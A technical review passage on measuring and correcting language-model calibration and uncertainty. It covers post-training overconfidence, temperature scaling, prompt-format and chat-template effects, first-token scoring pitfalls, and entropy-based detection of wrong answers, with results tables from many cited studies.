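Recent models show the same pattern as GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions on MMLU, using the same plain prompt for both because the chat template adds a smaller error of its own.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, post-trained (%) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
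|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 79 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68 | 70 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81 | 82 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49 | 57 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Accuracy rose for every model, and so did the calibration error. Within each family, the increase in error was smaller for the larger model.

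The main reason is that rewards ask for the best answer and not for matching frequencies. In the 70–30 example, the reward alone favors always choosing A, but many training procedures also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, the best possible distribution is

p_new(v) ∝ p_base(v) × exp(r(v) / β)

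where r(v) is the average reward for token v, in this case 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.78. With a weaker one (β = 0.2), it rises to 0.95. The chance that A is correct remains 0.7 throughout. The 0.95 is the best rate at which to write A under these rewards, so it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of how likely A is to be right.

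Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize two further explanations from other researchers. One is that the models that score responses during training often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. The other is "preference collapse", in which training on preferences moves the probability of acceptable alternatives to the favored answer.

However, rewards are only part of the explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the total variation distance (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) between models' outputs and the distributions they had been asked to follow. After instruction tuning, the average distance was greater by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. Public descriptions of that Mistral model mention only training on examples, not reinforcement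 learning from human feedback. The base models were also unreliable, and none matched either of the target distributions with five options.

Further training can also have the opposite effect if its examples have the right frequencies. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models on prompts that asked for samples from mathematical distributions. In one version, the training examples were random draws from the requested distribution. The models became much better at following distributions they had not seen in training, including some described in ordinary language. The result shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to sharpen a model's probabilities, though following a requested distribution is a different skill from estimating how often one's answers are right.

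### Fitted temperature

The standard correction for miscalibration is to divide the model's logits by a fitted temperature, leaving the model itself unchanged. To fit the temperature, one tries different values on questions with known answers and keeps the one that gives the lowest average loss on the correct answers. Unlike a sampling temperature, which affects the tokens the model writes, a fitted temperature can be applied afterwards, when converting the logits into a confidence.

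Suppose a calibrated base model answers three equal-sized groups of two-option questions and gets 55%, 70% and 90% right, respectively. Reward training with β = 0.2 then sharpens its probabilities according to the formula above.

| Share of answers that are right | Confidence after reward training | Confidence after dividing logits by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
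| 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.89 |

In the 70% group, the two logits differ by about 2.85 after reward training. Dividing the logits by 3 reduces the difference to 0.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. The temperature with the lowest loss over all three groups is almost exactly 3, and it cuts the ECE from 0.15 to 0.01. A single temperature works here because reward training widened the difference between the logits by a similar factor in each group, between 2.8 and 3.5. Something similar may explain why a single temperature of 2.5 worked well for Kadavath and colleagues.

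A single temperature can't correct a model's confidence when different questions need opposite corrections. If a model has a confidence of 0.9 on history questions but gets 60% right, and a confidence of 0.7 on chemistry questions but gets 90% right, it needs a higher temperature for history and a lower one for chemistry. Post-trained models that reason in writing had this problem in Nakkiran and colleagues' results: they were underconfident on one set of mathematics problems and overconfident on the other.

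Language models are also hard to calibrate because most tokens in a response are not the ones whose confidence matters. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature fitted to whole responses mainly reflects ordinary connecting text and leaves the model overconfident about facts. Their method adds a small network that computes a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. The network learns to raise the probability of the model's first choice when that choice matches the example response, and to flatten the distribution when it doesn't.

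The table gives the ECE on three benchmarks. Xie and colleagues fitted both kinds of temperature to a general set of instructions and responses, without using any of the test questions.

| Model and questions | No correction | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
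| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

The per-token version was better in every row, though it barely helped Qwen on TriviaQA. The single temperature helped far less here than in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. The models differ, so the reason is uncertain, but a temperature fitted to whole responses may be too low for the answers.

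Neither version can correct a wrong answer, because changing the temperature never changes which option ranks first. Accuracy in Xie and colleagues' tests therefore stayed the same. With four options, the top one also always has a probability of at least 0.25, so no temperature can calibrate a model on a set of trick questions if it gets only 10% of them right.

A temperature fitted to a few answer options can also be badly wrong for the full vocabulary. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 99,999 others. A temperature of 2.5 raises the probability of each of those other tokens only slightly, but their combined probability rises from 1% to more than 99%. Real distributions are less even, but this is still a reason to apply such a temperature only to the options it was fitted on.

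Developers can instead fine-tune the model to restore its calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared this approach with a fitted temperature on models that had gone through preference training. In its plots for a Llama and an OLMo model, calibration error was highest after DPO alone, lower with a fitted temperature, and lowest with the fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can also change which answer ranks first, so accuracy has to be measured again.

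## How prompt format changes the readings

A language model computes the next-token distribution from the whole prompt, including line breaks, spaces and the markers around each turn. The same question formatted in two ways can therefore give different entropies and top-1 probabilities. Some format changes move probability from one answer to another. Others move it to a different spelling of the same answer, or to an opening word such as "Sure" that doesn't answer the question.

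*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how much layout alone can matter. The table gives its results for the base model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, with the same questions and options in every row. The researchers calculated confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the answer labels to sum to 1.

| Layout | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Options labeled with letters | 63.9 | 0.005 |
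| Letters in parentheses | 64.2 | 0.011 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2 | 0.019 |
| Options placed before the question | 48.0 | 0.027 |

Moving the options ahead of the question lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Since the ECE stayed low, the average top-1 probability must have fallen too, by roughly ten points or more. Many other format changes affect only one of the two.

### The chat template

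Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, the fixed markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore usually changes the prompt format as well as the model. To avoid this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompt in their MMLU comparison of six models. They then retested the post-trained versions with the chat template. The table adds the resulting ECE for three of the models.

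| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, post-training raised the ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The template accounted for about half of the total increase in the two Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. The two prompts differ slightly in wording, so the 2.7 points may not come entirely from the markers. Both prompts end with "Answer:", which opens the assistant's turn in the chat version.

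Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options instead of only the chosen one, which affects its size. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, and the other three options share the remaining 0.1 equally. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 for the chosen answer. It is 0.067 for each of the others, which have a probability of 0.033 and are each correct 10% of the time. The average gap over all four options is 0.1, half the gap for the chosen answer.

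Some of the published values don't fit this definition. Gemma 3 4B with the template has an accuracy of 58% and a Brier score of 0.42, but a Brier score averaged over all four options cannot exceed 0.36 at that accuracy. The figures may describe only the chosen answers. The comparison between the three conditions holds either way, but comparing these values with an ECE from another paper would be unwise.

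The template also affects open-ended writing. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time. Most of them compared time to a river or a weaver when their templates were used, but without templates they also compared it to a mirror, an architect and a currency. The evidence is a plot of text similarity, which doesn't show how much entropy changed.

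### An answer in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. They repeated this for every option, so most of the answers placed in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen. They measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", by a stated percentage, and by a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

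Confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn than in the user's turn, on average by 16 percentage points for "true", 18 for the stated percentage and 27 for the verbal scale. The difference in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers in its own turn, by 8 to 22 points.

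They call this an ownership bias. Their explanation is that an answer's presence in the model's own turn acts as evidence that it is correct, because the model would otherwise have produced a different one. The wording may also contribute, since the percentage version uses "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

One paper recommends moving the answer to the user's turn before asking for a confidence, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But any general drop in confidence improves the ECE of an overconfident model, even if the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's plots, confidence generally didn't clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

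### When the first token is not the answer

A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of the letters A to D at the first position of the response. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this made sense for base models, which follow instructions so poorly that their written answers are hard to interpret. But a chat model may open with "Sure" or "The answer", in which case the probabilities at the first position mostly reflect its style.

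Suppose a model is answering a multiple-choice question, and its first-token probabilities are 0.70 for "Sure", 0.25 for "The", and 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005 for A, B, C and D. The top-1 probability is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.81 nats, and both mainly reflect uncertainty about how the response will open. If the probabilities of the four letters are rescaled to sum to 1, A has a probability of 0.40 and the entropy over the letters is 1.28 nats. This apparent weak preference for A is based only on the 5% of cases in which the response starts with a letter. After the words "The correct answer is", the same model might give C a probability of 0.95.

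Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely letter at the first position with the option given in the model's full written response, which a trained classifier identified. On opinion questions, where the classifier was 99% accurate, the two disagreed in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B. Refusals to answer caused many of these disagreements, but far from all. The table shows results for MMLU when the prompt asked for only a single letter.

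| Post-trained model | Disagreement (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) | Accuracy, written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

The problem persists in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most likely first token on MMLU was a valid answer letter. They then began the assistant's turn with the fixed text "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and checked the next token.

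| Post-trained model | Valid letter, no opening (%) | Valid letter, fixed opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 |

The opening also helped when they compared only the letters' probabilities. It raised MMLU accuracy in all eight models they tested, whereas an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised it in four and lowered it in four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the opening also reduced the ECE, computed with adaptive bins, from 0.206 to 0.129.

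A valid answer letter at the start of a response may not be the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of "A" as the first word of "A possible answer could be C". They looked for such cases by counting the different tokens that followed a valid letter, and found that the continuations varied much less with the fixed opening.

### Several spellings of one answer

Some tests score the text of each option instead of its letter. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this gives a low score to a correct answer with many common synonyms, because each wording takes probability from the others. In one example, a question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". The model may well assign more probability to "Bathtub", which is right but isn't an option.

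With invented probabilities, the distribution might look like this:

| Continuation | Probability | Listed as an option? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bathtub" | 0.40 | No |
| "A bathtub" | 0.20 | No |
| "Puddle" | 0.15 | Yes |
| "Whirlpool bath" | 0.10 | Yes |
| Everything else | 0.15 | No |

The model gives baths a total probability of 0.70, but "Puddle" is the more probable of the two options. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 makes the reading more misleading, because it raises the apparent confidence in "Puddle" to 0.60.

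Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic ending such as "the answer is:", without the question. If the probabilities without the question are 0.005 for "Puddle" and 0.001 for "Whirlpool bath", the ratios are 30 and 100, so the method picks "Whirlpool bath", the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The ratios aren't probabilities, so they can't give an entropy or a calibrated confidence.

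Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, propose adding up the probability of all the valid answers as a check. If the probability left over is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competing spellings can't have changed the choice. In their example, "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", its total would reach only 0.45. The confidence is still uncertain, because the total for "Whirlpool bath" and its synonyms could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. In the invented example above, the leftover is 0.75 and the gap is 0.05, so the check fails.

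Listing the options in the prompt is the easiest way to raise the total probability a model gives to them. With lettered options and one solved example, this total came close to 100% in all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. On MMLU, accuracy rose with the total in two post-trained models, but in two base models the formats with the highest totals tended to give the lowest accuracy. A high total shows that the model has picked up the format, but the model may still choose the wrong answer.

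Letters avoid the problem of synonyms, but each letter still has separate tokens with and without a space in front. Suppose that after "Answer:" the tokens with a space have probabilities of 0.62 for B and 0.25 for A, and the tokens without one have 0.02 for B and 0.04 for A. A program that reads only the tokens without a space and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 would report A with a confidence of 0.67, even though B is more probable overall.

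The readings also depend on whether the prompt includes the space before the answer letter. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token is the space and letter together. If the prompt already contains the space as a separate token, the model has to produce the letter alone, which is not how the tokenizer would normally split this text. *Mind the Gap* compared the two formats on 15 models. Keeping the space and letter in a single token lowered the ECE of the base model Gemma 3 4B from 0.074 to 0.017, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.026 to 0.005. It made no difference to the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE was 0.20 in both cases, and the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B got slightly worse.

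### Biases from examples and option order

Prompts often include a few solved examples, which shift the probabilities towards certain answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four movie reviews labeled positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the choice and order of the examples.

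The effect of prompt format was traced to three biases in the model. It favored labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in the training text. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by one negative example, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

To measure the combined bias, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the new review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.5, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the content-free input. Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling,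 so the prediction changes to "Negative". In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, and the correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Contextual calibration removes a model's constant preference for certain labels without needing labeled data, but it doesn't make a confidence of 0.8 correspond to 80% accuracy. It also assumes that an empty input, such as "N/A", is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match exactly, not because of the prompt's bias.

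An example in the prompt can shift first-token probabilities even if its content is only a placeholder. Wang, Ma and colleagues used a template whose sample question had the options "Option 1" to "Option 3" and ended in "Answer: C". With this template, Llama 2 70B gave C the highest first-token probability on about 85% of the opinion questions, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

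They also shuffled the options of each question ten times and computed the entropy of the ten resulting choices. For Llama 2 7B with the least restrictive instruction, the entropy was 1.19 for first-token choices and 0.41 for written answers. Written answers were more consistent in five of the six models. Llama 2 7B refused up to half of the questions, which may exaggerate its difference because a refusal counts as the same answer in any order.

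### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a prompt can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up with a single wording. Suppose one wording gives answer X a probability of 0.95 and answer Y 0.05, and another wording reverses them. The entropy is 0.20 nats for each wording, but 0.69 nats for the average of the two distributions. The difference of 0.49 nats measures the disagreement between wordings, using the same formula that measures disagreement between models.

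In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how rewording a question affects an uncertainty score. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style sets. For each question, they sampled twelve answers, either all from one wording or two from each of six wordings. They scored uncertainty by how widely the answers spread in meaning, and measured the score's AUROC.

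| Model and questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

The paraphrases helped the chat model and made almost no difference to the base model. They also helped GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, spreading twelve answers over four wordings raised its AUROC from 0.835 to 0.874 with no additional sampling.

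Cox and colleagues also computed the share of the total spread that came from differences between wordings. With six answers from each of two wordings, this share would be about 17% by chance alone. On Natural Questions, the share was 26% for the base model and 32% for the chat model. They conclude that post-training makes a model more sensitive to phrasing. However, the share would also rise if post-training only made answers to the same wording more alike, so the AUROC results are better evidence that paraphrases add information.

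In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with twelve prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on a set of science questions by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. They argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of the scoring method.

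That is good news about what models can do, but it doesn't support using the option probabilities as a measure of confidence, because those probabilities varied. Stable average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In Hua and colleagues' human check of 300 questions, 73% were answered correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

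A single entropy reading can help predict which answers will change when a question is reworded. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical model that answers questions about images changed its answer to 13% of the questions when they were reworded, even after training meant to prevent this. Entropy was 0.17 nats higher on those questions than on the others, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82.

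Some rewordings have little effect on the readings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) paraphrased 24 scenarios without removing any information. The distributions stayed within a preset distance of the original in 94% of cases in one test and 100% in another, although changes of order caused larger shifts.

### Controlling for format

The first control is to keep the exact prompt fixed, down to the last space, when comparing models or questions. Different papers rarely use the same prompt. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, *Mind the Gap* reports an ECE of 0.005, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.066. The two papers used different prompts and may have computed ECE differently. The best way to compare a base model with its post-trained version is to run the post-trained one both with and without its template, as Sanz-Guerrero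 and colleagues did.

Varying the prompt format also helps, because a fixed format has the same biases every time. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a four-option question and assigns a probability of 0.7 to A and 0.1 to each other letter, regardless of the order of the options. In any single order it looks fairly confident. If the options rotate through all four positions, each option's average probability is 0.25, and the apparent confidence disappears. Averaging over paraphrases works the same way for preferences that depend on wording. The entropy should be computed from the averaged probabilities, because averaging the separate entropies leaves out the disagreement between prompts.

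Rewording a prompt can spread out a model's answers without matching the true distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o answered survey questions in the role of different people. For 57% of the combinations tested, the same person gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions. Varying the phrasing and option order between calls brought the overall results 21% closer to those of real respondents, but asking the model directly for the distribution of responses cut the error by more than half.

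Every reading taken from a list of options should include the total probability of the valid answers before rescaling, counting each letter with and without a leading space. If that total is 0.98, the rescaled probabilities are almost the same as the model's own. If it is 0.05, as in the example with "Sure", a fixed opening is worth trying first. If the total stays low, the written answer is a better guide to what the model would choose.

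## Telling correct answers from wrong ones

A score can flag mistakes without being calibrated, as long as it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. AUROC measures how reliably it separates the two. Recent tests of scores based on next-token probabilities have found AUROCs ranging from nearly 0.9, on short factual questions, to 0.5 (no better than guessing) or below. The AUROC depends heavily on how long the answers are, how researchers combine the values for each token, and how many errors the model makes with high confidence.

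### The 2016 baseline

The method is older than today's language models. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, applied it to classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. They recorded the top-1 probability for each test example and measured how well it distinguished the examples a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. They also used it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

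Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that top-1 probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence, and they reported its average for wrong predictions to show this.

A classifier makes one prediction per input, so their test needs only one probability. For a written answer, the result also depends on which tokens' probabilities one uses and how one combines them.

### Short factual answers

If the answer is a name or a date, its first token often determines the rest. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured the entropy of the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They compared it with a more compute-intensive method that samples ten more answers and counts how many mean the same as the greedy one. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the AUROCs for 1,000 questions from each of two factual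 question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 27 | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 25 | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 19 | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 64 | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 62 | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
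| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 52 | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

First-token entropy had a higher AUROC than agreement in every comparison, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly equal. Entropy requires generating one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.02 on average. These results make sense if the first token decides the answer, because sampling ten answers then mostly means sampling that token ten times from a distribution whose entropy can be computed directly.

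Averaging over the whole answer also works when answers are short. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) computes the entropy contributed by the 15 most likely tokens at each position and averages it over the answer. On TriviaQA, this average, called the entropy production rate, had an AUROC between 0.746 and 0.814 for four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

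They then trained a detector on the same data. Its inputs are the entropy contributions (−p log p) of the 15 most likely tokens at each position, with each rank's contribution both averaged over the answer and taken at its maximum. A logistic regression learns a weight for each input from answers labeled right or wrong. The detector raised AUROC on TriviaQA to between 0.820 and 0.858, an average gain of 0.07. On WebQuestions, which it had not trained on, the average gain was 0.04, and AUROC was only 0.648 to 0.732. In a test with one model, using more than about ten ranks made little difference, which helps where an interface returns only a few logprobs.

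Moslonka and colleagues also tested whether entropy can show when a model lacks the document it needs. They wrote 50 questions about a company's annual report, and models answered them with and without the relevant pages. The entropy production rate distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.910. They warn that the method can also flag uncertainty about wording, especially at the beginning of an answer.

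### Why one token matters less in a long answer

In a long solution, one high-entropy token hardly changes the mean entropy. Suppose entropy varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and wrong answers differ from right ones only in having an extra 1.1 nats at one token. In a 5-token answer, this raises the mean by 0.22 nats, which is about one standard deviation of the mean. In a 500-token answer, it raises the mean by 0.002 nats, about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the means are normally distributed, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by mean entropy is 0.76 at 5 tokens and 0.53 at 500.

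Mean entropy can still help tell correct long solutions from wrong ones if the uncertainty extends over many tokens. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 20 solutions to each of the 500 MATH500 problems at a temperature of 1, and computed entropy from the raw distributions.

| Score | Average, right solutions (nats) | Average, wrong solutions (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
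| Mean entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise between neighboring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Highest entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

Mean entropy differed between correct and wrong solutions by 0.194 nats per token, or 97 nats over a solution of 500 tokens. A single position can have at most about 12 nats, so the wrong solutions must have been more uncertain at many positions. A solution's highest entropy was the weakest score for telling the two apart, probably because even a correct solution usually contains a very uncertain position. The highest entropy in a correct solution averaged 3.147 nats, which is equivalent to a choice among about 23 equally likely tokens.

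The sampling temperature may have contributed to the difference. The model solved 48% of these problems at a temperature of 1 and 67% at 0.25, so many of the errors at the higher temperature probably began with an unlikely token. Such tokens tend to lead to more uncertain text, so the same test at a lower temperature might give a lower AUROC. In the temperature sweep by Wu and colleagues, low entropy was also an unreliable sign of a correct answer on hard questions.

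Other studies disagree about how entropy changes within a faulty solution. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), entropy rose briefly where the reasoning first went wrong and stayed higher in later faulty segments. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on the harder AIME 2024 problems, entropy fell similarly in right and wrong solutions. One of its two models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Ding and colleagues used. The trend may still help in other cases. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used the slope and shape of uncertainty over a solution to train a classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.702 for an earlier method.

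### Length and difficulty in the same score

Response length can separate correct answers from wrong ones better than entropy does. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which tested Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K problems, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.706 and highest entropy 0.724. Length alone reached 0.849, and entropy added nothing to it. Length was less informative on GSM8K in *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), which tested other models. Its AUROC there was only 0.48 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 on MATH500. Because a total logprob falls with every additional token, part of its apparent success on some benchmarks may come from length. Reporting the AUROC of length alongside that of an uncertainty score would show how much of the score's success length could explain.

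AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. When answers to many questions are pooled, a score can do well just by separating hard questions from easy ones, even if it doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests the two tasks separately for four scores, including entropy and top-1 probability. The scores discriminated better across questions than between answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and in 34 of them the difference was larger than sampling error could explain. The two tasks use slightly different measures, however. A score may therefore be useful for deciding which questions to refuse but much less useful for picking the best of 20 answers.

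Ding and colleagues did find a difference between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones had higher mean entropy on 88% of the 463 problems that had both. However, this compares the averages of all the wrong and all the right solutions, which are easier to tell apart than two individual solutions.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of token probabilities with models' stated confidence, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to use cautious wording if it was unsure. The token score is the exponential of the average logprob over the response. For the last column, another model rated how cautious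 the wording was.

| Model | Token probability | Stated number | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning mode | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.752 |

Cautious wording had the highest average AUROC over all the models. For small models, though, this partly reflects how well they followed instructions, because the judge tended to rate malformed responses as uncertain and many of those were wrong. The study also discarded 17% of responses on average because a program couldn't extract the answer or a confidence from them. The token score averages over the explanation as well as the answer, which puts it at a disadvantage, but it was still the best of the three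 for Qwen3 14B in reasoning mode.

In Tao and colleagues' token-probability results for the Qwen3 family, AUROC was higher after post-training in five of the six sizes with a base version, but ECE was worse in all six. They nonetheless write that post-training improved both calibration and ranking in the family. The ECE result is hard to interpret, though, because the score is an average over an explanation and was not designed to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

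Stated confidence did much worse in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions. For multiple-choice questions, models reasoned about each option separately and judged whether it was correct. The instruction-tuned models nearly always stated one of a few high numbers, which had no meaningful relation to correctness, though some reasoning models did better. These results may conflict with those of Tao and colleagues partly because the models in that study rated only the answer they had chosen.

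Müller and colleagues also tested Claim Conditioned Probability, which multiplies together a confidence score for each token. In a long response, the product approaches zero whether the answer is right or wrong. With a confidence of 0.99 per token, it is 0.007 after 500 tokens. In their tests, the most reliable measure was how often ten sampled responses gave the same answer. Tao and colleagues likewise found that for Qwen3 32B, agreement with ten more samples had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.688 for token probability.

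Sampling has a clearer advantage here than on short factual questions because the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions conclude that the total is 42 and 40% conclude that it is 45. Once a solution contains "so the total is 42", the model may give "42" a probability of 0.999 as the final answer. The entropy at that token is about 0.01 nats, but the entropy over sampled answers is 0.67 nats.

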